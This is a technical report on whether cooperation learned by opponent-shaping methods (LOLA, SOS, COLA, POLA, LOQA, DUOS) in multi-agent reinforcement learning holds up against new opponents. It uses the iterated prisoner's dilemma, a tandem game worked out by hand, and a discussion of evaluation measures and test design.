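# Does cooperation learned by opponent shaping survive a change of opponents?

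## The game, the learners and how to measure whether cooperation survives

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error, each from its own numerical reward. An agent trained by such a method, called a shaper, takes into account that the other agents are also learning and chooses its behaviour partly to influence what they learn. The methods attracted attention because ordinary learners do badly in social dilemmas, where each party gains by letting the other down but both lose if both do it. Shapers often reach cooperation where ordinary learners fail, but usually with the partners they trained with. Whether that cooperation holds with a new partner is a separate question, and testing it requires a game, a set of opponents and a choice of what to measure.

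### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting gets a player more points whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3.

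In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players repeat the game, so a player who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. This can create new equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that permanent defection stops being the only equilibrium if the game is infinite or, equivalently, ends with some fixed probability after each round. If the players know which round is last, both defect in it because no later cooperation is at stake. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start.

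A strategy can use the whole history of play, but much of the work on shaping restricts it to a memory-one policy, which depends only on the previous round. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write such a policy as five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With the player's own move listed first and the outcomes in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, always-cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1), always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0), and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) shows why this form is convenient. Two memory-one policies turn the repeated game into a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, and this chain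 has only four states, so the payoffs of any pair can be calculated.

Payoffs for the three simplest strategies can be calculated by hand. The table gives the row strategy's average payoff per round over a 20-round match.

| Strategy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Mean, own copy included | Mean, own copy left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
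| Always-defect | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.40 | 3.10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 2.32 | 1.98 |

Against always-defect, tit-for-tat loses the opening round 0 to 5 and then defects for the remaining 19. It averages 19/20, or 0.95, per round, and its opponent averages 24/20, or 1.2. Tit-for-tat never outscores the opponent it is playing. Always-defect has the highest score in this small field because it can exploit an unconditional cooperator.

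Tit-for-tat earned its reputation against a different set of opponents. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in the 1980s with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and tit-for-tat won the second, which had 63 programs. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run again and found a mean cooperation rate of 75%, with only roughly the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperating less than half the time. Many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and had written programs to cooperate with it.

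Tit-for-tat is well known to be vulnerable to accidents. Suppose each intended move flips with a small probability ε. One accidental defection draws a retaliation, which draws another, and the two players alternate between exploiting and being exploited, averaging 2.5 each. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Because both players only copy, nothing pulls them back towards cooperation, and in a long match the four outcomes come up equally often. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3. Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would earn the same, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also notes.

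A smaller ε slows the fall in expected payoff to 2.25 but does not change that limit. By round t a move has passed through t chances of flipping, so each player cooperates with probability (1 + q)/2, where q = (1 − 2ε)^t, and the expected payoff in that round is (9 + 4q − q²)/4. With one error in a hundred moves, the average payoff is 2.90 over the first 20 rounds and 2.46 over 200, so a 20-round test would miss most of the loss.

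Other memory-one policies recover from mistakes. Win-stay, lose-shift (1, 0, 0, 1) repeats its move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the round after that. Against always-defect, however, it cooperates every other round and averages 0.5, about half of what tit-for-tat gets. When Knight and colleagues added 1% noise to Axelrod's field, mean cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped below tenth place.

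Payoffs vary from paper to paper. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, whereas Foerster and colleagues give 0 for defecting on a cooperator, −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating with a defector. Scores can't simply be converted from one scale to the other. Halving Axelrod's numbers and subtracting 2.5 reproduces the first three of Foerster's payoffs, but it gives the exploited cooperator −2.5 instead of −3, so being exploited is relatively worse in Foerster's version. This report therefore states the payoffs alongside each score, except where they are Axelrod's.

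### Why naive learners defect

A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. After each match, it slightly adjusts its probabilities toward what would have earned more against the opponent's current policy.

When two of these learners start with memory-one policies that cooperate with probability one half in every state, each faces an opponent whose choices don't depend on its own. Against such an opponent, cooperation earns 1.5 a round and defection earns 3, with no later consequences, so both learners shift towards defection. Cooperation can be better if the opponent reciprocates enough. If the opponent cooperates with probability p after a cooperation and r after a defection, steady cooperation earns 3p a round and steady defection earns 1 + 4r, so cooperation is better only when 3p exceeds 1 + 4r. With p at one half, r would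 have to be below one eighth. Random starting policies seldom contain that much reciprocity, and p also falls as both learners drift towards defection. Once p is below one third, cooperation is worse whatever the value of r. Neither learner takes into account that its own defection helps teach the other to defect.

Experimental results from Foerster and colleagues are consistent with this. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners with exact gradients ended at an average of −1.98 a round, close to the −2 that permanent mutual defection gives.

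Bertrand and colleagues prove an exception for Q-learners, which keep a table of how much reward they expect from each action after each outcome and usually take the action with the highest entry. Both players share one table. If its entries for cooperation start high enough, the pair escapes always-defect. Repeated mutual defection lowers the entry for defecting until it falls below the untested, optimistic entry for cooperating, and because the players share the table, both switch in the same round. They then provably learn win-stay, lose-shift.

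The result requires the discount factor, which is the weight of the next round's reward relative to this one's, to exceed the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, that ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, and the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues also give 1. A discount factor is always below 1, so the theorem does not cover either version of the game above, though it is a good reason not to say that naive learners always defect. It also does not cover play against an unfamiliar opponent, because the same table plays both sides.

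A shaper treats the other player as a learner rather than as fixed. It considers what the opponent is likely to learn from the present exchange, and acts so that the opponent, in pursuing its own reward, learns behavior that benefits the shaper. If cooperating with the shaper brings more reward than defecting, a learning opponent will come to cooperate without any change to its goals. Pairs of agents using LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues believed to be the first method of this kind, scored −1.06 per round, where full cooperation scores −1. Shaping does not guarantee a fair outcome, because a shaper may also learn extortion, which makes cooperation the opponent's best reply while the shaper keeps the larger share of the gain.

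### What exactly is on trial

In this literature, "the agent" can mean three things, and test results for one may be misleading about another. It can be a frozen policy, which is a table of probabilities that stays the same in every match. It can be a network with fixed weights that adapts by using a memory of past play, which is called in-context learning. Or it can be a learning rule that keeps updating its policy as it plays.

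Lee and colleagues ran a control that shows how differently a learning rule and the policy it produces can perform. Their method, DUOS, trains a neural network in advance to act as a learning rule. Once deployed, the network revises a small policy after every 20-round match, over a lifetime of 50 matches. In the last match against a naive learner, DUOS earned 4.39 a round and the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds. Lee and colleagues then froze the policy DUOS had reached by match 50 and replayed the lifetime against the same naive learner from the first match. This time, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of the last match's rounds and the frozen policy earned 1.37 a round. The final policy did well only when it followed the earlier policies that led to it. Anyone who tests only the final policy will correctly find it weak, but will be wrong to conclude that the learning rule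 is weak too.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Two LOLA agents that have trained together mostly finish with policies close to tit-for-tat. If one of these policies is frozen, it will treat new opponents much as tit-for-tat does. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how LOLA's updates would change the policy if learning continued against a new opponent.

The behavior of agents that adapt in context depends on when their memory is cleared. In the tournaments of Lee and colleagues, SHAPER, a shaper built on a recurrent network, keeps its memory through all 50 matches of a lifetime. A history-based variant of M-FOS, another shaper, starts each match with a blank memory. An evaluator who cleared SHAPER's memory between matches would be testing a different and probably weaker agent under the same name.

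### The panel of opponents

Fixed strategies are natural opponents to start with because they take little compute to run and the best response to each is known. Playing against always-cooperate tests whether an agent exploits an opponent that never retaliates, always-defect tests whether the agent lets itself be exploited, and tit-for-tat tests whether it can sustain profitable cooperation for the whole game. Win-stay, lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, are also worth including. None of these strategies learns, so the agent cannot shape them, and any cooperation has to depend on how it responds from round to round.

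Naive learners do learn, and most shapers trained against them. Testing against only one is hardly enough, because a shaper whose influence depends on how fast its opponent learns could pass at one speed and fail at another. The naive learner in the tournaments of Lee and colleagues took steps of size 25, while those that DUOS trained against took steps of size 3 at first and later between 1 and 10.

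When a shaper faces another shaper, each tries to steer the other, so a method that assumes a naive opponent is relying on a false assumption. Exploiters are opponents trained to maximise their own reward against one given agent, and they are used to look for a worst case that the rest of the panel may have missed. The last category is changing groups, in which partners leave and newcomers arrive, or more than two agents play at once. In these groups, what an agent has taught one partner may not carry over to the next.

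A small panel of opponents can be informative. Axelrod found that an entry's scores against five of the 63 programs accounted for nearly 98% of the variance in overall scores, and in the rerun by Knight and colleagues the same five still accounted for about 96%. But those five represent only the field they came from. When the original programs played alongside 209 newer strategies in one tournament, the best of them, which was not tit-for-tat, finished 16th. Most of the strategies that placed above it had parameters set by automated training.

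### Five measures and how each can mislead

U(a, b) is the average reward per round that agent a earns against agent b. Agent a's own return is U(a, b) averaged over the agents b in the panel. Joint welfare is U(a, b) + U(b, a), which is 6 under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection. The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a player cooperates. The gap between self-play and cross-play is the return an agent earns with a copy of itself minus the return it earns with agents that trained separately. Lee and colleagues measure exploitability as the return a freshly trained exploiter earns against the agent minus a baseline, which is the return tit-for-tat earns against the same agent.

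The agent was trained to maximise its own return, but this is probably the worst of the five measures for judging cooperation, because it ranks an agent highly for exploiting its opponent. Over a whole lifetime, DUOS averaged 3.96 against the naive learner, more than full cooperation could give it, and the naive learner averaged 0.90, less than it would have got from mutual defection. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern with language models as players. The shaper came close to the greatest possible exploitation, and its opponent was left with 0.1, again below the payoff for mutual defection in that game.

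Joint welfare reflects only part of this. An unconditional cooperator facing an unconditional defector gets nothing, yet the pair's total is 5 out of a possible 6. Cooperation rates have to be read player by player, because averaging them over the pair hides the same kind of imbalance. In the last match described above, DUOS cooperated in 16.4% of rounds, and the average of its rate and the naive learner's was 55%. Two evenly matched players who each cooperated a little over half the time would have the same average.

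A pair may also cooperate only because each agent was trained on the other. Suppose an agent cooperates in the first round and defects in the second, then cooperates from the third round on if its partner opened the same way and otherwise defects. With a copy of itself it earns 3, then 1, then 3 in each of the remaining eighteen rounds, an average of 2.9, so self-play alone would rate it nearly perfect. Now pair it with an agent that follows the same rule but opens with defect, then cooperate. Each earns 5 in one of the first two rounds and 0 in the other, and both defect for the remaining eighteen, so each averages 1.15. Even tit-for-tat, which cooperates in both opening rounds, fails to match the first agent's opening and averages 1.05 against it.

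Training can produce such conventions without anyone intending them, so tests should pair agents from separate training runs. Lee and colleagues paired DUOS agents from different runs and found that they settled into cooperation much as identical copies do. Across both kinds of pairing, DUOS earned an average of 2.93 a round. The result is meaningful, but the test is mild because the agents share a method, a set of training opponents and a designer. Against the seven other shapers in the same tournament, DUOS earned between 1.28 and 2.58.

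A strategy can achieve low exploitability simply by giving up on cooperation. Exploitability here is how much more per round the best reply earns against a strategy than tit-for-tat does, and it can be calculated exactly for fixed strategies in a single match of 20 rounds. Against always-defect, the best reply earns 1 and tit-for-tat earns 0.95, so the exploitability is 0.05. Against tit-for-tat, the best reply is to cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 3.1, while another tit-for-tat earns 3, so the exploitability is 0.1. For always-cooperate it is 2. Always-defect is therefore the least exploitable of the three, but it earns only 1 against its own copy, compared with 3 for tit-for-tat.

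This definition counts what the exploiter gains, but the owner of an agent will care about what the agent loses. The two amounts are equal in a zero-sum game but can differ in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, an exploiter of always-cooperate earns 2 more than it could against tit-for-tat, while its victim's payoff falls from 3 to 0.

An agent whose cooperation survives a change of opponents would have to do well on several of these measures at once. With cooperative partners it had never met, joint welfare would be close to 6 and split fairly between the players. The gap between self-play and cross-play would be small. Against defectors and exploiters, the agent's own return would not fall much below 1.

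### Choices that can reverse a verdict

Even once the measures are chosen, the answer can depend on how the test is set up, most clearly on how long it runs. Errors lower the scores of two tit-for-tat players slightly over 20 rounds and greatly over 200. When the agents are learning, the number of matches also matters. An early version of DUOS, from before its training against exploiters, came third in the prisoner's dilemma when Lee and colleagues ran 10 matches and first when they ran 50. Players who know when a match will end can also defect just before it does, so Axelrod, who had announced a fixed length in his first tournament, kept the lengths secret in his second.

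Chance plays a larger part than single results suggest. Axelrod ran his second tournament once. Knight and colleagues repeated it 25,000 times with different random seeds, and a program other than tit-for-tat won in 36.7% of the repetitions. With learning agents, results also depend on the seed of the training run, and training takes so much compute that there are usually only a few runs. Lee and colleagues used five for DUOS and three for SHAPER. When they tried to reproduce a published shaper called LOQA from the settings in its paper, one run in three matched the reported result. Even five successes in five runs are not conclusive, because a method that works only 55% of the time will achieve that about once in twenty attempts.

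Whether self-play counts in the average can decide the winner of a small tournament. If always-cooperate is removed from the table above, only tit-for-tat and always-defect remain. Tit-for-tat then wins by 1.98 to 1.10 if each also plays its own copy, but always-defect wins by 1.2 to 0.95 if they don't. In Axelrod's field a program's own copy was only one of 63 opponents, and Knight and colleagues found that tit-for-tat came first with or without self-play. Modern tournaments between shapers are much smaller. Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament had nine entrants, and they excluded self-play from the average and reported it separately. M-FOS ranked fourth on average return and eighth in self-play.

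Which methods are in the field matters for the same reason. In Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither yields, adding SHAPER to the field moved DUOS from first to third and a method called Reciprocator from third to first, although neither method had changed.

Finally, a single ranking can include agents with very different access to their opponent. In the matrix games of Lee and colleagues, DUOS sees the moves and its own payoffs. The main version of M-FOS receives the opponent's complete policy after every match. Reciprocator receives the policy and the opponent's payoffs, and before each update it also plays 2,048 unscored practice matches against that policy. An opponent met for the first time outside the laboratory is unlikely to reveal its policy or payoffs, so an agent that relies on them will have to guess them.

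## Checking whether the shaper's assumptions about its opponent hold

A shaper needs its opponent's policy and payoffs to predict what the opponent will learn next. If the prediction is wrong, the shaper adjusts its behaviour to changes the opponent won't make. The harm depends on which part of the prediction is wrong. LOLA is a good place to start because its whole prediction fits in one line of algebra and most later methods correct part of it.

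### How LOLA predicts a learning step

Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the numbers that fix the two players' policies, such as the five cooperation probabilities of a memory-one policy. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the total reward each player expects. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest while θ₂ stays where it is. LOLA first predicts that the opponent will take one such step of its own:

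Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and η, the look-ahead rate, is the assumed size of the opponent's step. LOLA then improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the reward it expects after that step. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Both factors of the product depend on θ₁, so differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives

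∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

A naive learner uses only ∇₁V₁. The term η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂ corrects that gradient to account for the opponent's policy after its learning step. The shaping term, η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁, multiplies the effect of agent 1's policy on the opponent's gradient by the effect of the opponent's policy on agent 1's value.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term favours reciprocity. The shaper gains when the opponent cooperates, and it can shift the opponent's gradient towards cooperation either by cooperating more often after the opponent cooperates or by cooperating less often after it defects.

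Implementations of LOLA differ in which terms of the first-order expansion they keep. Foerster and colleagues dropped the correction term and kept the shaping term. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) kept both in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) describe an exact version in *COLA*, which skips the expansion and directly differentiates the reward after the predicted step. In most games they tried, the exact and first-order versions learned similar behaviour. But in Chicken at high look-ahead rates, first-order LOLA crashed while exact LOLA swerved.

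All these versions assume that the opponent is learning, that it maximises V₂ by gradient ascent with step size η, and that it isn't shaping in return. They also require the value of θ₂.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Letcher and colleagues built a game in which LOLA does badly. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push x and y into their pedals, with negative numbers for pedalling backwards. Each has a loss, which is a negative reward, so lower is better:

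L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term penalises the riders for working against each other, and the other term rewards each for pedalling forwards. With s = x + y, both naive learners have the gradient 2s − 2, so they stop when s = 1. Their total loss is 2s² − 2s, which is 0 at s = 1. It would be −0.5 at s = 0.5, but neither learner could lower its own loss by moving there alone.

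When both riders use exact look-ahead with a rate of 0.1, rider 1 predicts that rider 2 will change y by −0.2(s − 1), which would bring the sum to 0.8s + 0.2. Rider 1 therefore expects that pushing one unit harder will raise the sum by only 0.8, because rider 2 will ease off by 0.2. Rider 1 minimises (0.8s + 0.2)² − 2x, and setting the derivative to zero gives 1.6(0.8s + 0.2) = 2, or s = 1.3125. Rider 2 reasons the same way and arrives at the same sum. The total loss is now about 0.82, so if the riders share it equally, both are worse off than two naive learners.

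At this resting point, each rider predicts that the other will ease off by 0.0625, and neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Their first-order version settles at a sum of s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α) for a rate of α, which is 4/3 at α = 0.1. That implies an average loss of 4/9 per rider, which matches what they measured over 300 training runs. Without the correction term, as in the original LOLA, the sum would be 1.25. All three versions overshoot, by different amounts.

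### What each false assumption costs

Shaping benefits the shaper in this game when its prediction is right. Against a naive rider who learns at the predicted rate of 0.1, the sum settles near 1.12, while the shaper pushes 0.024 harder at every step and the naive rider eases off by the same amount. The shaper's loss falls by 0.049 a step without limit, and the naive rider's loss rises just as fast.

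Suppose instead that rider 2 has stopped learning and stays at y = 0.5. A plain learner would choose x = 0.5 and lose 0. The shaper chooses x = 0.8125, again bringing the sum to 1.3125, and loses about 0.098. Its choice assumes that rider 2 will concede in response, but rider 2 never does and loses 0.72 instead of 0. A fixed opponent is therefore a fair test of a shaping rule as well as of a finished policy, because it shows how much loss the rule causes when the opponent isn't learning.

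An opponent that learns more slowly than expected falls between these cases. If rider 2's true rate is 0.01, the shaper still wins in the long run, but its loss falls by only 0.011 a step. Overestimating the rate can sharply increase the shaper's loss. Against the frozen rider, a look-ahead rate of 0.05 adds 0.015 to the loss, 0.1 adds 0.098, and 0.2 adds 1.23. At 0.5, the shaper predicts that rider 2 will cancel any push completely, so it keeps pushing harder indefinitely.

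A very low look-ahead rate is not a safe default either, because the shaping term shrinks with it. When Willi and colleagues trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a rate of 0.03, every method they tried, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection. They point out that the assumed rate may differ from the opponent's real one, but their experiments use equal rates. The tandem figures show how a mismatch can do harm, but they don't establish how large a mismatch LOLA can tolerate in the prisoner's dilemma.

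Shaping seems less sensitive to the assumption that the opponent follows a gradient. If rider 2 jumped straight to its best reply after every move by the shaper, it would retreat faster than predicted, but the shaper would still gain 0.08 a step because rider 2 would be moving in the predicted direction. Foerster and colleagues ran a tournament between LOLA and several learners that don't take the step it predicts, including Q-learners and methods that improve their policies at variable speed. LOLA had the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies, a zero-sum game.

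Some opponents may instead hold beliefs about whom they are facing and choose the best reply to those beliefs. A shaper can try to influence the beliefs, but it has to know how the opponent revises them. Suppose an opponent thinks tit-for-tat and always-defect are equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule. If it allows a 10% chance that any move is a mistake, seeing the shaper cooperate on the first move raises its belief in tit-for-tat to 90%. If it allows 40%, the same move raises that belief only to 60%. The shaper has to assume a value for this error rate, as LOLA does for η, and if it assumes the wrong value, it will stop signalling too early or signal more than it needs to.

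A shaper that is wrong about its opponent's payoffs can do worse than a plain learner. Suppose rider 2's loss is (x − y)² − 2y, so that it does best by matching rider 1's push and adding a little. When the shaper pushes harder to make rider 2 retreat, rider 2 pushes harder too. The shaper ends with a loss of 1.41, where a plain learner would have a loss of 1. A shaper that knew the true payoffs would ease off instead and have a loss of 0.86. The mistaken shaper does worse entirely because it predicts rider 2's response with the wrong sign, and more training doesn't correct this.

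Knowing the opponent's parameters is another strong requirement, and Foerster and colleagues tested what happens without it. Their agents estimated the opponent's policy from its past moves and used the estimate in the LOLA formula. They played the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. An agent that ignores colour collects coins of its own colour about half the time. LOLA agents collected their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

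These percentages may be unreliable. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found bugs in the original Coin Game code, one of which settled every tie in favour of the red agent, and they consider the original results irreproducible. They corrected the code but also used a different network and a later form of LOLA, and in this version the LOLA agents soon learned to take every coin.

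The remaining assumption, that the opponent doesn't shape back, fails whenever two LOLA agents meet. This hurts both agents in the tandem game but appears to help them in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents each earned −1.04 a round, while a LOLA agent facing a naive opponent earned −1.28, on a scale where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2. Each LOLA agent wrongly assumed that the other wasn't shaping it, but these errors led towards reciprocity. A false assumption is therefore a reason to run a test, but we can't predict the result without looking at the game.

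### SOS and COLA

Letcher and colleagues' repair, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), starts from an older method they call LookAhead, which predicts the opponent's step but treats it as given. LookAhead therefore keeps the correction term and drops the shaping term. On the tandem it stops at s = 1, as naive learners do. In the prisoner's dilemma it mostly defects, because it has no term for influencing what the opponent learns.

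SOS adds the shaping term back with a weight between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. If full shaping would oppose LookAhead's direction too strongly, SOS reduces the weight until the two directions agree. When every player's gradient is small, it reduces the weight further, in proportion to the square of the gradient's length. Shaping is therefore strong early in training and fades as the players approach a resting point.

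This rule let Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to stable fixed points if the learning rate is small enough and the players start nearby. At these points, every player's gradient is zero and the curvature of the losses doesn't push the players away. In 300 runs on the tandem game, SOS reached an average loss of 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA. On the prisoner's dilemma, it mostly learned tit-for-tat, and its results were almost identical to LOLA's.

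The guarantee covers stability and does not rule out mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues set the threshold for the final fading low to keep SOS from settling at a poor fixed point. Like LOLA, SOS assumes a naive opponent whose learning rate and payoffs are known. Willi and colleagues found that at high look-ahead rates in Chicken, SOS crashed just as first-order LOLA did.

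Willi and colleagues addressed a different fault. When two LOLA agents meet, each predicts that the other will take a naive step, but both take LOLA steps. If each predicts a LOLA step instead, both take second-order steps, so each prediction is again one order too low. Raising the order further doesn't always help. On the tandem game with a rate of 1, starting from s = 1, the naive update is 0, the LOLA update is 4, the next two orders give 12 and 28, and the sequence never converges.

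COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks directly for a pair of update rules that fit each other. If f₁ and f₂ are the two players' updates, it requires

f₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

COLA represents the updates with two neural networks and trains them to shrink the difference between the two sides of each equation. In the tandem game, at a look-ahead rate of 1, the squared difference was 128 for LOLA and practically zero for COLA.

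Willi and colleagues proved that making the updates consistent does not cure the overshoot, although earlier work had suggested that LOLA's inconsistency was the cause. Each rider still has a reason to push even when it correctly predicts the other. On the tandem at a rate of 0.1, their formula for consistent updates gives a resting sum of about 1.17 and a total loss of 0.40, which is about half of exact LOLA's loss but more than the 0 that naive learners reach.

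The table compares the methods on the tandem game at a rate of 0.1. Its entries are derived from the methods' update rules, using exact look-ahead for LOLA and the stable linear solution for COLA.

| Method | Total loss with a copy | Own loss against a rider frozen at 0.5 | Long-run change in own loss per step against a naive rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA | 0.82 | 0.098 | −0.049 |
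| COLA | 0.40 | 0.029 | −0.029 |
| SOS | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this game, the methods that gain more from a naive opponent also lose more to a copy and to a frozen opponent. SOS avoids these losses by giving up the endless gain from a naive opponent. Other games may not have this trade-off. In the prisoner's dilemma, early shaping can determine which equilibrium the players reach, so SOS can let the shaping fade without losing its benefit.

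COLA's clearest advantage is at high look-ahead rates. In a simple zero-sum game with losses xy and −xy, Willi and colleagues proved that LOLA and SOS move ever further from the solution at any rate above 1, while linear consistent updates converge at every rate. In the prisoner's dilemma at a rate of 1, COLA came close to the best possible total payoff with a strategy like tit-for-tat but noisier. Its updates were not fully consistent there, but its consistency error was 1.06, compared with 381 for fourth-order LOLA. At a rate of 0.03, ordinary LOLA was more consistent than COLA, with an error of 0.002 compared with 0.16.

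COLA assumes that the opponent uses the matching COLA update instead of assuming that it is naive, but there may be more than one matching pair. On the tandem at a rate of 1, one consistent pair is stationary at s = 2 and another at s = −1. Agents from separate training runs could therefore each be consistent with their own training partner but wrong about each other's updates when they meet. Willi and colleagues found similar solutions across five runs on the tandem and matching pennies, so the problem may be rare in practice. Pairing updates from different runs would test this more directly.

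### POLA and the way a policy is written down

Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA makes an assumption that concerns neural network weights more than the opponent's motives. Two networks can have different weights and make identical choices in every situation. Because LOLA measures its steps in weights, it can update them differently and produce different policies. If the opponent's weights are unknown, there is no right set to guess.

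Zhao and colleagues showed the effect with memory-one policies, using payoffs equivalent to those of Foerster and colleagues. In one version, each of the five situations has its own parameter. In another, raising the parameter for the situation "I cooperated and the other defected" also lowers the other four by twice as much. Both versions can express exactly the same policies. A third version uses a neural network. All three started close to random play. The final cooperation probabilities are averages over 20 runs and both players. The player's own move comes first in each column heading.

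| Method and form of policy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, separate parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, linked parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| POLA, separate parameters | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
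| POLA, linked parameters | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

LOLA with separate parameters learns tit-for-tat exactly, but with linked parameters it rarely cooperates except after the other player has exploited it. When Zhao and colleagues made cooperation more rewarding, the network version's probability of continuing mutual cooperation rose from 0.41 to 0.97, and when they made it less rewarding, the probability fell to 0.03.

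Proximal LOLA, or POLA, measures the size of an update by how much it changes action probabilities. The agent looks for the policy that scores best after the opponent's predicted update, minus a penalty for moving far from its current behaviour. It predicts the opponent's update using a similar penalty. Because the objective no longer depends on the weights, two networks that behave identically should still behave identically after an update. Solving the problem exactly is usually too hard, so the practical versions take many small gradient steps towards the solution and achieve this property only approximately. The POLA rows of the table show how close they come.

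Policies described as tit-for-tat can also be only loose approximations of it. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agents earned over 80% of the best joint reward and cooperated with a probability below 0.65 after the opponent defected. A single policy with the averages in the table's last row would cooperate with always-defect in about a fifth of rounds and earn 0.80 a round with Axelrod's payoffs, where steady defection earns 1. A policy with the neural-network averages would cooperate only 3.5% of the time, even though it is more likely to cooperate after a first betrayal, because its response to mutual defection matters more against a persistent defector.

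In a harder test, the agents used recurrent networks that could remember the whole match. Over ten runs, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other, while LOLA agents often learned to defect throughout. The trained POLA policies also defected with high probability against a program that always defects. Results in the Coin Game were similar. In both games, POLA did nearly as well when it had only observed moves to work from.

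However, the agents used a very large number of observations. In the full-memory prisoner's dilemma, they refitted their model of the opponent on 200 batches of 2,000 matches between sets of updates, or 400,000 matches of 50 rounds. Each set of updates then used another 600 batches in simulation. An agent that meets a stranger will not get 400,000 matches before its first adjustment, and the stranger may change over that many matches. POLA removes the dependence on weights, but it still requires a good estimate of the opponent's behaviour and knowledge of its payoff, and it still predicts that the opponent will improve that payoff by a step of a set size.

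### LOQA and opponents that follow their action values

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the opponent's choices already reflect its action values, rather than predicting a learning step. An action's value is the reward the opponent can expect if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual. If Q(s, b) is the value of action b in situation s, LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses b with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, b)).

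A LOQA agent shapes its opponent by changing the values of the opponent's actions. If the agent defects more often after the opponent's defections, defecting becomes less valuable to the opponent, and the predicted probability of defection falls. The agent can calculate this effect from the matches it has just played. Its update combines the ordinary term for its own choices with a term for the predicted change in the opponent's choices. LOQA has no look-ahead rate to set and does not differentiate through the opponent's learning, which saves a lot of computation. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a Coin Game agent in 2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8 hours for POLA.

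In an evaluation of ten fully trained agents over 50 episodes on a 3-by-3 grid, LOQA agents earned an average of 0.3 with each other, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA earned −0.05 and POLA earned −0.03. The best possible score against such an agent is about 0, so neither method loses much to it.

The tests of POLA and LOQA against defectors used policies that had finished training, so they can't show what would happen if the agents kept learning against an opponent that violates their assumptions. Freezing one rider on the tandem does test this. The corresponding experiment in the Coin Game would keep training the shaper while the defector stays fixed.

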